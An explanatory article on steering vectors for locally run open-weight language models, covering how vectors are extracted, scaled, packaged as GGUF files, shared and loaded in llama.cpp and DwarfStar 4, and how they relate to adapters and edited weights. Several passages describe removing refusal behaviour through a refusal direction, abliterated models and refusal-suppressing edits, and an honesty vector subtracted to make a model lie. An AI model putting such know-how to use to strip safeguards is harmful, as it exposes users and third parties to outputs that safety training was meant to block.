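# Steering vectors as shared files for open-weight language models run locally

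## What a steering vector is

A steering vector is a list of numbers used to change how a language model behaves. While the model is producing text, software adds the vector to the model's internal state or uses it to delete part of that state. Someone who wants more cheerful answers from a chatbot could use a steering vector instead of asking for them in the prompt or training the model further on cheerful writing. Steering doesn't change the prompt or the model's parameters, which are the billions of numbers set by training.

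Steering a model requires access to its calculation, which most people can get only with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters come as a checkpoint, the complete file or files that hold them. A local model is an open-weight model that someone runs on their own hardware, where its developer can't see how it is used. Customers of a closed service don't have this access, because they only send text to a company's servers and get text back. Sean Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, gives the example of GPT-5.5, for which only OpenAI can find steering vectors or offer them to users.

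Local use usually depends on quantisation, which means storing the parameters at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits each, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The model loses some accuracy as a result.

### The hidden state

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this list and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the list. This running list is the hidden state, which research papers also call the residual stream or activations. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. In GPT-2-XL, an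 OpenAI model from 2019, the hidden state has 1,600 numbers per token. One vector for each of its 48 layers would total 76,800 numbers, a tiny fraction of the model's 1.5 billion parameters.

Everything the model computes about a text, including the tone of its reply, has to pass through the hidden state. Many researchers suppose that traits such as tone correspond to directions in the hidden state, and that moving it along the right direction strengthens the trait. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes this "linear representation hypothesis" as widely held. Steering depends on the hypothesis being at least roughly true.

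Refusal is one such behaviour. A model trained only to predict text will continue almost anything, so developers train it further on human feedback. People judge its responses, and training shifts the parameters towards the kind they prefer. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat, which several steering experiments have used, in this way for both safety and helpfulness. The resulting tendency to decline harmful requests is stored in the parameters and acts through the hidden state, as cheerfulness does, and researchers have found a direction for it too. A company that runs its own model can also put filters around it, but a local model has only its training unless the user installs other safeguards.

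### Making a vector from pairs of prompts

The recipe most hobbyists know comes from AI researcher Theia Vogel's blog post *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, on vgel.me. Mistral-7B is a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. To make a happiness vector, a user writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait, such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", each followed by the same opening words of a reply. The software runs the model on both prompts, records the hidden state at every layer for the last token, just before the model continues the sentence, and subtracts the sad hidden state from the happy one. It repeats this for many pairs with different openings, then reduces the differences to one direction per layer.

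The pairing matters because a hidden state carries everything about the text. If the happy prompts were all about weddings and the sad ones about funerals, the difference would contain the subject as well as the mood. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) prefer matched pairs for this reason in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, but note that they are hard to get for some traits. Even matched pairs can introduce unintended traits. When Vogel tried to make a "self-aware" vector, Mistral-7B began to describe itself as a system for analysing human emotions.

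The simplest way to combine the differences is to average them. Suppose a model had a hidden state of only three numbers, and two pairs of prompts gave the differences (1, 3, 0) and (−1, 5, 0). Their mean is (0, 4, 0). The changes in the first number cancel, leaving the increase in the second number that both pairs share. Rescaling the mean to length one gives the direction d = (0, 1, 0). *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used the mean over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise.

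Vogel instead used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean from every point. In the example, that removes (0, 4, 0), which is the shift we want to find, and leaves (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The first principal component then runs diagonally, 45 degrees away from d. For behaviours such as honesty, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), whose method Vogel adapted, gives a formula that first flips the sign of every other difference. The differences become (1, 3, 0) and (1, −5, 0), subtracting their mean leaves (0, 4, 0) and (0, −4, 0), and the result is again (0, 1, 0). PCA also does not determine which end of the line is the happy one, so somebody has to test that separately.

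How much the choice between PCA and the mean difference matters depends on the prompts. Zou and colleagues compared methods on a direction for utility (how good or bad a situation is for the person in it), and both worked, though the mean difference did better. Wehner and colleagues relay the objection that the direction of greatest variation need not be the direction of the shift. *Two bugs in repeng*, by bamdad, a user of Vogel's library, gives a clear example. bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans" and varied only the negative one. At every layer, the PCA vector exactly matched the main variation among the negative prompts and had almost nothing to do with oceans. bamdad doesn't report this problem for ordinary sets, in which both prompts vary, but does report a second fault that affects those sets too. The library's PCA step uses unseeded random numbers, so identical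 inputs give a slightly different vector each time. The difference is too small to notice for strong traits, but for weak or abstract ones the similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Once the direction exists, there are two common ways to apply it. Write h for the hidden state at some layer and token, d for the direction with length one, and a for the steering strength, the number that multiplies the vector before the software applies it. Addition is

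h' = h + a d

With h = (2, 1, 0) and a = 2, the new hidden state is (2, 3, 0), which is further along the happy direction. With a = −2, it is (2, −1, 0), which is on the sad side of zero. The later layers then process the altered hidden state as they would any other.

Projection removal deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h · d) d

The dot product h · d multiplies matching entries and sums them: 2×0 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. Subtracting 1 times d from (2, 1, 0) leaves (2, 0, 0). Addition moves every hidden state by the same amount, whereas projection removal subtracts however much of d is present. So (2, 5, 0) also becomes (2, 0, 0), and a hidden state with nothing along d stays unchanged. Removing a happy–sad direction makes the model's output neither happy nor sad, to the extent that this one direction controls it.

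Zou and colleagues tested whether a direction is necessary for a task by removing it. If the model then does worse, the direction was contributing to its performance. Their comparison on utility also showed that a direction that can be used to read a trait from the hidden state may not work for steering. A direction from logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, was the most accurate at predicting which of two situations was better, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed the model's output.

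A steering vector can be added at one layer of the model, or a separate vector can be added at each of several layers. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at a single layer, to every token after the user's prompt. They found the strongest effect at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13-billion-parameter version. Vogel applied a separate vector at each of a range of layers.

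### Steering strength

Vogel's honesty vector shows the effect of changing the strength. To make it, she told Mistral-7B to pretend to be an honest or an untruthful person, and used about 300 simple facts cut off at various points. This took a little over a minute. She then asked the model what it would tell its boss if it were late for work after a long party and did not want to lose its job.

| Steering strength | What Mistral-7B answered |
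|---|---|
| −2 | The sky was green today, and it has a secret weapon in its pocket (a pencil) |
| −1.5 | The party was really a work event, and it stayed late to finish important projects |
| −0.3 | An apology for staying out late at "a social gathering" |
| 0 | An apology that puts the late night down to "unforeseen circumstances" |
| +2 | It would be honest, explain the situation and say sorry |
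| +3 | A global pandemic has caused a global pandemic that has caused a global pandemic |

The software always chose the most probable token, so the differences did not come from random sampling. However, these are single answers to one question, so they illustrate the effect but can't measure it. The happiness vector worked the same way, though Vogel does not state the strength used in that example. When asked what being an AI feels like, the unsteered model replied that it has no feelings. With the vector added, it called being an AI "absolutely fantastic", and with the vector subtracted, it spoke of feeling worthless.

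A vector can affect more than its label suggests. Using an honesty vector made from prompts about the model's own honesty, Vogel asked the model whether a person who wants to know how to avoid prison has honest intentions. The model answered yes with the vector added and no with it subtracted, so the vector also changed its answers about someone else's honesty.

Panickssery and colleagues measured the effect of steering strength on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, using 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept correction, the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour was 0.45 at a strength of −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at +1. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it was 0.56 at −1, 0.63 without steering and 0.60 at +1, so adding that vector made the model slightly less sycophantic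 on this test.

Increasing a steering vector's strength far enough always damages the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out why in a simplified model and checked the predictions on eleven real models. Near zero, the harm to the model's general prediction of text grows with the square of the strength, so a small push does little harm, and doubling it causes about four times as much. As the strength increases, most words connected with the trait become more probable, then less probable as a handful of tokens comes to dominate.

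The extreme case follows from normalisation, a step in which the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size before using it. If a d is far larger than h, almost nothing of h survives the rescaling, so the next token depends almost entirely on the vector rather than the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", which relate to joy but do not form a sentence. Vogel's pandemic loop looks like an earlier stage of the same collapse, since the answer still contains some attempt at an honest explanation. The model looped even though her settings penalised repetition. She could not say why honesty brought up a pandemic, but she suggests that the model may store the two ideas in overlapping directions.

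A strength of 3 for one vector can't be compared directly with a strength of 200 for another, because the effect also depends on the vector's length and the size of the hidden state at that layer. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and storm, avoids this problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the hidden state's usual size. It tests eight values from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, but the writing lost coherence at high strength. Steering from calm to storm was easier than steering from storm to calm.

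The damage in ordinary use varies a good deal between studies. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a coherence score of 49.3 for steered text, against about 88 for text from prompting alone, with more repetition and more non sequiturs. Panickssery and colleagues also saw quality fall at larger strengths, so they kept to a smaller range, where they found no significant loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Much of a vector's usefulness therefore depends on its strength, which is not part of the direction and which someone has to find by trial.

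### From research to hobbyists

By 2016, researchers could add a smile to a generated face by moving the image generator's internal state along a direction. Work published in 2022 extracted steering vectors from language models, but each vector needed its own optimisation run. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) removed that step with a method called activation addition. The method subtracts the hidden states for one short prompt, such as "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love", and adds the difference to the model's hidden states as it processes a different prompt. GPT-2-XL had completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A wedding vector raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2 per cent to more than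 90 per cent at the best layer. Making a vector this way needs no training, so any machine that can run the model can do it.

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced the term "representation engineering" for a wider programme that used the same directions to monitor a model as well as to change it. Adding their honesty vector made a model tell the truth despite a prompt to lie. Subtracting the vector made it claim that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

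Both groups released their code, but Vogel's Python library, repeng, brought the method to hobbyists. According to its download page, PyPI's *representation engineering / control vectors*, the library can produce a vector "in less than sixty seconds". By 18 February 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) had recommended Vogel's post to his blog's readers in *Representation Engineering*, calling the vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply". Vogel called them control vectors, and users of llama.cpp, a popular program for running local models, use the same term for a steering vector saved as a file. Interest has since grown as the models have improved. Goedecke was prompted to write in 2026 by DwarfStar 4, a version of llama.cpp cut down to run a single strong open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It had steering built in from its first release, though at that point the feature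 did little more than make answers longer or shorter.

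## How vectors are packaged, shared and loaded

Someone who wants a local model to write more ornate prose can download a ready-made steering vector from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and load it in llama.cpp alongside the model. A programmer who goes by jukofyork publishes a large library of these files for fiction writing. Some shift the balance between narration and dialogue, and others change how hopeful a story is. The vector that moves prose between simple and ornate is a good example to follow from creation to use, because jukofyork has published the code and prompts used to make it.

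### Making a set of files

jukofyork's *control-vectors* provides the program that makes the files. The program builds each prompt from parts. It has 50 ways to begin an instruction, such as "Pretend to be", and 50 kinds of writer, such as "a novelist", which together give 2,500 openings. Ten pairs of endings ask for either simple or ornate prose, and 11,835 story ideas supply the subject. The program draws a random sample from the roughly 300 million combinations. jukofyork suggests a sample about as large as the number of entries in the hidden state (8,192 in one example), because estimating how the entries vary together takes at least as many samples as there are entries.

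Each sample has a version that asks for simple prose, one that asks for ornate prose and a baseline that asks for no particular style. The program subtracts the baseline's hidden state from the other two, then looks for a direction along which both styles differ from the baseline. Standard PCA on the difference between simple and ornate can pick out a direction along which only one style does. If simple prose moves the hidden state by a along a direction and ornate prose moves it by b, PCA ranks that direction highly when (a − b)² is large, which can happen even when b is zero. jukofyork's method uses the product a × b, which is zero unless both styles move the hidden state. The top-ranked direction was the right one about 90 per cent of the time, and in the remaining cases the program can combine several directions.

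Each axis has three files, one for each of its two styles and a "debias" file. The debias file is needed because a model's ordinary style may not be halfway between the two extremes. Suppose that, along the chosen direction at one layer, the ordinary style is at 0, simple prose averages −2 and ornate prose averages 6. The midpoint is 2, so the debias file holds a shift of 2. The style files hold the offsets from that midpoint, −4 for simple and 4 for ornate.

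| Files loaded, all at strength 1 | Position along the direction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Debias | 2, halfway between the styles |
| Debias and ornate | 6, the average for ornate prose |
| Debias and simple | −2, the average for simple prose |
| Ornate alone | 4, short of the ornate average |
| Simple alone | −4, beyond the simple average |
| Debias, ornate and simple | 2, because the two styles cancel |

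jukofyork therefore tells users never to load a style file without its debias file. The symmetry also means that the ornate file at a strength of −0.5 does the same thing as the simple file at 0.5.

The program skips the model's last layer, where jukofyork often found averages 10 to 100 times larger than elsewhere. At the other layers, it records what each layer added to the hidden state rather than the whole hidden state. This suits llama.cpp, because anything the software adds at one layer carries over to later layers. If the file held the full difference at every layer, these additions would accumulate, so 30 layers that each added 1 would add 30 in total.

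### Inside a GGUF control-vector file

llama.cpp uses the GGUF format for whole models, and a control vector is a very small GGUF file. It contains one row of numbers per layer, under names such as "direction.1" and "direction.2", and each number takes up 32 bits. jukofyork's program borrows its saving step from Vogel's repeng library. Besides the numbers, it writes the type of file ("controlvector"), the number of layers in the model and a "model hint".

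The model hint gives only the general type listed in the model's configuration. Successive versions of Mistral-7B share the type "mistral", for example, so the hint doesn't show which version a vector was made for. The file also doesn't record the prompts, the strength that works best or whether the vector needs a debias file. Users have to get that information from the file's name and the web page where they found the file.

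llama.cpp makes few checks of its own. Its developers introduced the loading code in March 2024, in llama.cpp's *llama : add support for control vectors*. This code rejects a file if the numbers aren't in 32-bit form, if the rows differ in length or if there is a row for layer 0, which llama.cpp doesn't steer. It fills in any missing layers with zeros. Then it compares the length of a row with the width of the model's hidden state, and stops if they don't match. It never reads the model hint. A vector made for a different model of the same width therefore loads without a warning, and shared widths are common. Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 both have 4,096 numbers per token.

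### A public library

jukofyork organises the library by model, since each one needs its own set of files. For an early test release, *creative-writing-control-vectors-BETA-v0.1*, jukofyork uploaded 28 files, four for each of seven models, from Mistral-7B to Qwen1.5-110B. Version 2.0 (jukofyork, in *creative-writing-control-vectors-v2.0*) keeps the same arrangement. Both releases carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files as long as they include the licence and mark what they changed.

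Some of the vectors are very specific. In *creative-writing-control-vectors-v2.5.1-EXPERIMENTAL*, jukofyork tried to stop models from writing that characters "steeled" themselves, a stock phrase in AI-written fiction. The contrasting prompts describe writers who show courage or determination without using the word.

Another contributor, gghfez, has since used jukofyork's method on newer models. For *gemma-3-control-vectors*, gghfez modified the program to support Google's Gemma 3 and ran it on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. *GLM-5-control-vectors* offers eight axes for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, including optimism versus nihilism, simple versus ornate language, and several dark personality traits.

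For *Kimi-K2.6-control-vectors*, gghfez planned to upload each vector after training and testing it, and delayed two of the personality vectors because they had failed their tests. gghfez publishes samples but does not describe the tests. Asked for a short story about a cat, the unsteered Kimi K2.6 wrote about one that maps dreams for a hidden library. With the nihilism vector, it wrote about a museum cat that "responded to nothing". With the optimism vector, it wrote about a stray kitten that a widowed firefighter takes home. Each is a single sample, but all three stories are coherent and the change in outlook is easy to see. gghfez also reports that the vectors can affect other output, such as the colours that the model picks for a user interface.

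Other makers provide very different amounts of information. schnapper79 published the vectors in *control_vectors* with no description. The package *Vivy1*, made for a small Gemma 4 model, includes a list that identifies the exact model file by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Users can check their own model file against that digest, which they can't do with a GGUF model hint.

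Hugging Face's own labels can also mislead. The site lists gghfez's set for GLM-4.6 as an adapter (a small trained add-on to a model's weights) and the Gemma 3 set as a quantised model, but a control vector is neither. For the Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 sets, it automatically displays instructions for running the download as a complete language model. These can't work, because the download contains only vectors. The correct instructions are in gghfez's text further down the page.

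Hugging Face's download counts suggest a small but steady group of users:

| Set of vectors | Downloads in the previous month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 (gghfez) | 510 | March 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 (gghfez) | 454 | May 2026 |
| Gemma 3 (gghfez) | 308 | November 2025 |
| GLM-5 (gghfez) | 136 | June 2026 |
| *control_vectors* (schnapper79) | 90 | April 2025 |
| Version 2.5.1 (jukofyork) | 60 | November 2024 |

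Probably fewer than 136 people downloaded the GLM-5 set, because Hugging Face counts every GGUF file as a separate download. The set has 24 files, three for each of eight axes, so six people who each downloaded all of them would account for the total. PromptLayer's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v3.0*, an entry in the software company's directory, lists 246,637 downloads for version 3.0 of jukofyork's main collection, which covers many models. Counting each file separately may partly explain this much larger figure. The entry is undated and doesn't give the period the figure covers, so it is weak evidence of how many people use the vectors.

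### Loading, scaling and combining

According to the file history of *cvector-generator* (2024), llama.cpp gained a built-in tool for making vectors on 15 June 2024, and on 25 June the developers added an option to average the differences instead of using PCA. Two days later, they made it possible to combine any set of vectors made for the same model.

The *cvector-generator* tool in llama.cpp works directly on GGUF models, including quantised ones, so a maker can use the same 4-bit file that they chat with. The example in its instructions is a happy-mood vector, with a suggested use above layer 10. The sample command applies the vector at a strength of 0.8 on layers 10 to 31, with a prompt for Llama 3 to sing a song.

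Users load a vector by adding one or two options when they start the program. According to the August 2025 manual for llama.cpp's *llama-cli*, one option loads a file at a strength of 1 and another lets the user choose the strength. Users can repeat either option to add more files. A third option sets the first and last layers to steer. llama.cpp multiplies each vector by its strength and sums the results into one vector per layer, which it adds to the hidden state of every token, including those in the user's prompt, which Panickssery and colleagues did not steer.

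The layer range applies to the combined vector, so a user can't use it to restrict one file to the early layers and another to the late layers. The maker of a file can limit which layers that file affects by leaving the others out.

Users who combine several vectors usually have to lower the strength of each. jukofyork's rule puts the highest safe strength for n equally weighted vectors between 1/n and 1/√n. The lower limit applies when the vectors all point the same way, because their lengths then add directly, and four vectors at 0.25 have a combined length of 1. The upper limit applies when the vectors are at right angles to each other. Four of those at 0.5 have a combined length of √(4 × 0.5²), which is also 1. Real vectors for related traits fall between these cases, so the strength for four of them should be between 0.25 and 0.5. The rule doesn't apply to debias files, which gghfez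 tells users to keep at exactly 1.

llama.cpp loads vectors only when it starts, so changing the strength means restarting the program and reloading the model. A variant called ik_llama.cpp can load and remove vectors while the model is running, which makes it much quicker to find a good strength by trial.

### Files that load but don't work

Before 27 June 2024, llama.cpp could combine two vector files only if they ended at the same layer. jukofyork (2024), in *creative-writing-control-vectors-BETA-v0.2*, warned that older versions would "silently load the first control vector" and ignore the rest. In fact, the original code prints a message about the mismatch, then continues with the vectors it has already added. A user who loaded vectors for darkness, chaos and "show, don't tell", in that order, might get only the darkness. The model would still start normally and write a dark story, so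 the other two vectors would seem weak.

A vector can also load correctly and have no effect. llama.cpp has separate code for each family of models, and at first only one family's code included the step that adds the vector. Developers had to add that step for every other family. In June 2024, they added it for Command-R, Qwen2 and several others. The problem returned as new models came out, and in 2026 developers added the step for Qwen3.5, Qwen-Next and the remaining models without it. Someone who tried a vector on one of these models in an earlier version could easily have concluded that the vector was bad.

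Makers introduce errors too. In the same 2024 release, jukofyork forgot to rescale the files to match the previous set, so their normal strength was 0.5 instead of 1. Anyone who loaded them at llama.cpp's default strength applied them at twice the intended strength. jukofyork could only add a note to the web page, because the file has no place to record a recommended strength.

Instructions also go out of date. In gghfez's notes for GLM-4.6 and GLM-5, a space separates the file name from the vector's strength, as in the August 2025 manual. The later notes for Kimi K2.6 use a colon, so a command copied from an older page may fail on a newer version of llama.cpp.

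Heavy quantisation can also cause problems. In *GLM-4.6-control-vectors*, gghfez warns that models quantised to about two bits per parameter may give irrelevant replies to very simple prompts such as "Hi" when reasoning mode is on. gghfez doesn't report whether the same models do this without a vector, so the vector may not be the whole cause.

### DwarfStar 4's plain matrix

DwarfStar 4 needs much less in its files because it runs only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Antirez, who created the Redis database, built it in about a week with help from GPT-5.5. To fit the model on a computer with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory, he stores some parameters at two bits and others at eight.

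The project's guide, DS4's *Directional Steering*, describes a steering file with no labels at all. It is a plain grid of numbers with 43 rows, one for each layer, and 4,096 columns. At four bytes per number, the size is

43 × 4,096 × 4 = 704,512 bytes

or about 0.7 megabytes. The model file takes up about 87 gigabytes, roughly 120,000 times as much. The tool that makes the vector writes a separate file of information about it, but DwarfStar 4 doesn't need that file to run, so the two can easily become separated when someone shares the vector.

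DwarfStar 4 also applies the vector differently. llama.cpp adds it to the hidden state at the end of each layer. DwarfStar 4 normally edits the output of the layer's feed-forward step, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. If y is that output, d is the direction with length one and s is the steering strength, then

y' = y − s (d · y) d

A strength of s changes an output's amount along the direction from c to (1 − s)c, so a strength of 1 gives projection removal. The table shows the result for an amount of 4 under this formula and under llama.cpp's addition with the same direction.

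| Strength | DwarfStar 4 | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |

The signs run in opposite ways. Positive strengths reduce the trait in DwarfStar 4 and increase it in llama.cpp.

The guide's example is a direction for brevity, made from 100 pairs of prompts that ask for the same information tersely or in detail. At a strength of −1, the model's explanation of why databases use indexes fell from 136 words to 67. At a strength of 1, it barely grew, to 140 words. On another question, about the internet's naming system, a strength of 2 lengthened the answer from 44 words to 171. Under the formula, a strength of 1 deletes the terse part of the output and a strength of 2 reverses it, which may explain the difference, but single answers to two different questions are too little evidence to confirm this. At −2 or −3, the model sometimes got stuck repeating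 itself.

Because d appears twice in the formula, reversing the direction changes nothing, so swapping the terse and detailed prompts would produce a vector with exactly the same effect. Whether a negative strength makes the answers shorter or longer depends on which side of zero the model's outputs already fall, which the maker has to find out by testing.

All this makes it risky to convert files from one program to the other, even for the same model. In a jukofyork-style set, the debias, simple and ornate vectors at each layer lie along the same line and differ only in length and sign. Converting them to DwarfStar 4's format would set every length to one, and its formula ignores the sign, so all three files would do the same thing. A DwarfStar 4 file loaded in llama.cpp would push the opposite way from what DwarfStar 4's instructions describe. The push would also have a length of one at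 every layer, and because hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer, its effect would shrink in later layers.

### Other programs that load vectors

The many applications built on llama.cpp don't automatically support control vectors, because each one also has to give users a way to choose a vector. In 2025, the settings file for Ollama, a popular application for running local models, had an instruction for loading an adapter but none for a control vector. Users of such an application can instead run llama.cpp's own server and connect a chat application to it, since many chat applications accept any server that follows OpenAI's message format.

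Two research tools from Zhejiang University come with ready-made vectors. EasySteer, released in 2025, adds steering to vLLM, a program for serving a model to many users at once, and includes vectors for eight areas of application. EasyEdit2, from the same year, has one component that makes vectors, another that applies them, and a library of existing vectors. Both tools are for people comfortable writing Python, while a llama.cpp user only has to download a file and add an option to the command that starts the model.

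## How a vector differs from a prompt, an adapter and an edited model

A user who wants more ornate prose from a local model can load a vector, ask for it in the prompt, load an adapter trained on ornate writing, or download a complete model that someone else has edited.

A prompt is text given to the model as input. It leaves the parameters unchanged but affects the hidden state, because the model processes every token of it. Sharing a prompt only requires posting the text.

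A steering vector also leaves the parameters unchanged, but it changes the hidden state directly. The recipient needs their own copy of the model and a program that can apply the vector.

An adapter adds to the model's weights, the parameters a layer multiplies its input by. A layer with weight matrix W and input x normally computes Wx. With a LoRA adapter, it computes (W + BA)x, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The number of columns in B is the adapter's rank. Here too, the recipient needs the original model, plus a program that loads adapters.

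An edited model is a complete checkpoint with different weights. Its maker has to upload the whole checkpoint, but any program that runs the original will normally run the edited version. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the formulas in *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) give sizes of 4,096 numbers for a vector, 8,192 for a rank-one adapter and about 16.8 million for a full edit.

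An abliterated model is an edited model whose weights someone has changed to suppress refusals. The idea comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who found a single direction that mediates refusal in each of 13 chat models (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). A normal model running with a refusal-suppressing vector loaded is not abliterated, even if it behaves identically, because its weights are unchanged. These methods are easy to confuse. Goedecke assumed that shared "uncensored" models were mostly LoRA fine-tunes until readers of his post told him about abliteration.

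### One change in three forms

The last three methods overlap more than their definitions suggest. Suppose d is a direction for ornate prose, with length one, and a layer's output is y = Wx. Projection removal at that point gives

y' = y − d(d · y) = Wx − d dᵀWx = (I − d dᵀ)Wx

Here dᵀ is d written as a row, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The last expression has the form of an ordinary layer with weights (I − d dᵀ)W, so someone can calculate those weights once, save them and then run the model without steering.

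Removing a direction d from a matrix's output gives the same result as editing the matrix W to remove it. Suppose the output has two numbers and the second measures ornateness, so d = (0, 1). If W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input x is (1, 1), the output is (3, 7), and removing d leaves (3, 0). The edited matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), so it also turns x into (3, 0).

The edit subtracts d(dᵀW) from W. This term is a column multiplied by a row, here (0, 1) and (3, 4), so it has rank one. A rank-one LoRA adapter is also a column multiplied by a row, and setting B to −d and A to dᵀW makes it do exactly what the vector did.

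DwarfStar 4's steering formula fits this pattern at any fixed strength s, with s d dᵀ in place of d dᵀ, and its guide describes the method as "a low-rank runtime edit". In practice, quantisation makes editing the weights slightly different from steering at run time. If the maker stores the edited weights at two bits each, rounding will make the edit less precise, whereas a program that steers at run time applies the edit at higher precision to the output of the rounded weights.

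### Where the equivalence fails

Plain addition, which is what llama.cpp does, can't be folded into a layer's weight matrix W. Adding a steering vector d at strength a changes the layer's output from Wx to Wx + a d, and the added term is the same for every input x. No change to W can produce a constant term, because any matrix multiplied by an input of zeros gives zeros. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that addition "cannot be absorbed into weights". Xu and colleagues show that it is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, a constant that some layers add after multiplying by W. Many current language models have no bias there, so someone editing the model would have to add one and use software that supports it. Standard LoRA doesn't change biases either. A rank-one adapter can approximate the addition if some entry of its input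 hardly varies, because it can use that entry in place of the constant.

Someone could therefore build a DwarfStar 4 vector into a model's existing weights, but usually not one of jukofyork's llama.cpp vectors. The closest edit to addition that the existing weights allow is amplification, which changes W to W + a d dᵀW. This scales the layer's existing output along d, so it can't create a trait that isn't there. Glass and colleagues used it to make five models' answers shorter. When prompts asked for a very short summary, answers fell from 108 tokens to 61 on average.

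Editing one layer's weights changes only what that layer adds to the hidden state. If the hidden state arrives with 5 units of ornateness and the layer adds 2, projection removal on the total leaves 0, but the weight edit leaves 5. Arditi and colleagues match projection removal exactly across the whole hidden state only by editing every matrix that writes to it. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, prove a more general version for a simplified layer. Fine-tuning the weights can't rescale the part of the hidden state that bypasses the layer, and steering after the layer can't separate that part from what the layer added. In their experiments, training both kinds of change together performed up to 3.8 per cent better than training either alone.

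Conditional steering is the other exception. Saved weights apply to every token in the same way, so they can't reproduce a rule such as "remove ornateness only when there is a lot of it", or one that skips the tokens in the user's prompt.

### Hard cases

Merging a vector into a checkpoint produces an edited model, in which a user can no longer turn the vector down separately. Whether anyone can undo the merge depends on its strength. At half strength, the second row of the example matrix becomes (1.5, 2), and anyone who knows d and the strength can double the row to recover (3, 4). At full strength, the row becomes (0, 0), and restoring it requires the original checkpoint.

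Merging doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will last, even if the edit itself remains in the model. Glass and colleagues edited models to suppress refusals, then trained them further on general example answers, of which roughly one in a thousand was a refusal. The edit lost 69 per cent of its effect on average. Yet across all their experiments, including those on brevity, further training reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit itself. The models seem to have learned another way to refuse.

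An adapter can be made without training. *Thomson* (2026) finds a direction from a difference of means, calculates rank-one edits from it and holds each edit as a LoRA adapter while an automatic search tries different directions, locations and strengths. These are still adapters because an adapter is defined by how the file stores the change and how software applies it.

The same reasoning covers a vector learned by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues trained some vectors this way and calculated others from mean differences. The same program can load both kinds. Adila and colleagues trained small functions whose output depends on the current hidden state. These came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters. They aren't steering vectors in the sense used here, because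 no fixed direction describes them. They are closer to adapters attached to the hidden state. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) formally links another kind of learned steering to adapters by rewriting it as a restricted LoRA-style update plus a bias term. The proof assumes that the model's response to small changes is roughly linear.

The last case is a vector applied only after the model has finished reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and DwarfStar 4 can now steer only the answer. It can also turn steering off while the model is calling tools such as a web search. The timing is a setting in the program, so the vector file stays the same. A program that could switch on an adapter at the same moment would get the same result from the rank-one version. A program could therefore control the timing of either a vector or an adapter loaded at run time, but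 not of a change saved into the model.

### Differences in use

| | Prompt | Loaded vector | Loaded adapter | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To undo it | Delete the text | Unload it or set the strength to 0 | Unload it | Return to the original checkpoint |
| Strength | Only through wording | Any number | Any number, if the program allows it | Fixed by the maker |
| Use at chosen moments | Partly, by placing the text later | If the program allows it | If the program allows it | No |
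| Combining several | Add more text | Add the vectors | Add the adapters | Make a new checkpoint |
| Extra work | Reading the added tokens | Very little | Little | None |
| What the person running it sees | The text | A file and a strength | A file | The model's name |

Removing a vector, prompt or adapter, or returning to the unedited model, affects only what the model writes next. Its earlier replies stay in the conversation, where an ornate paragraph can make another more likely.

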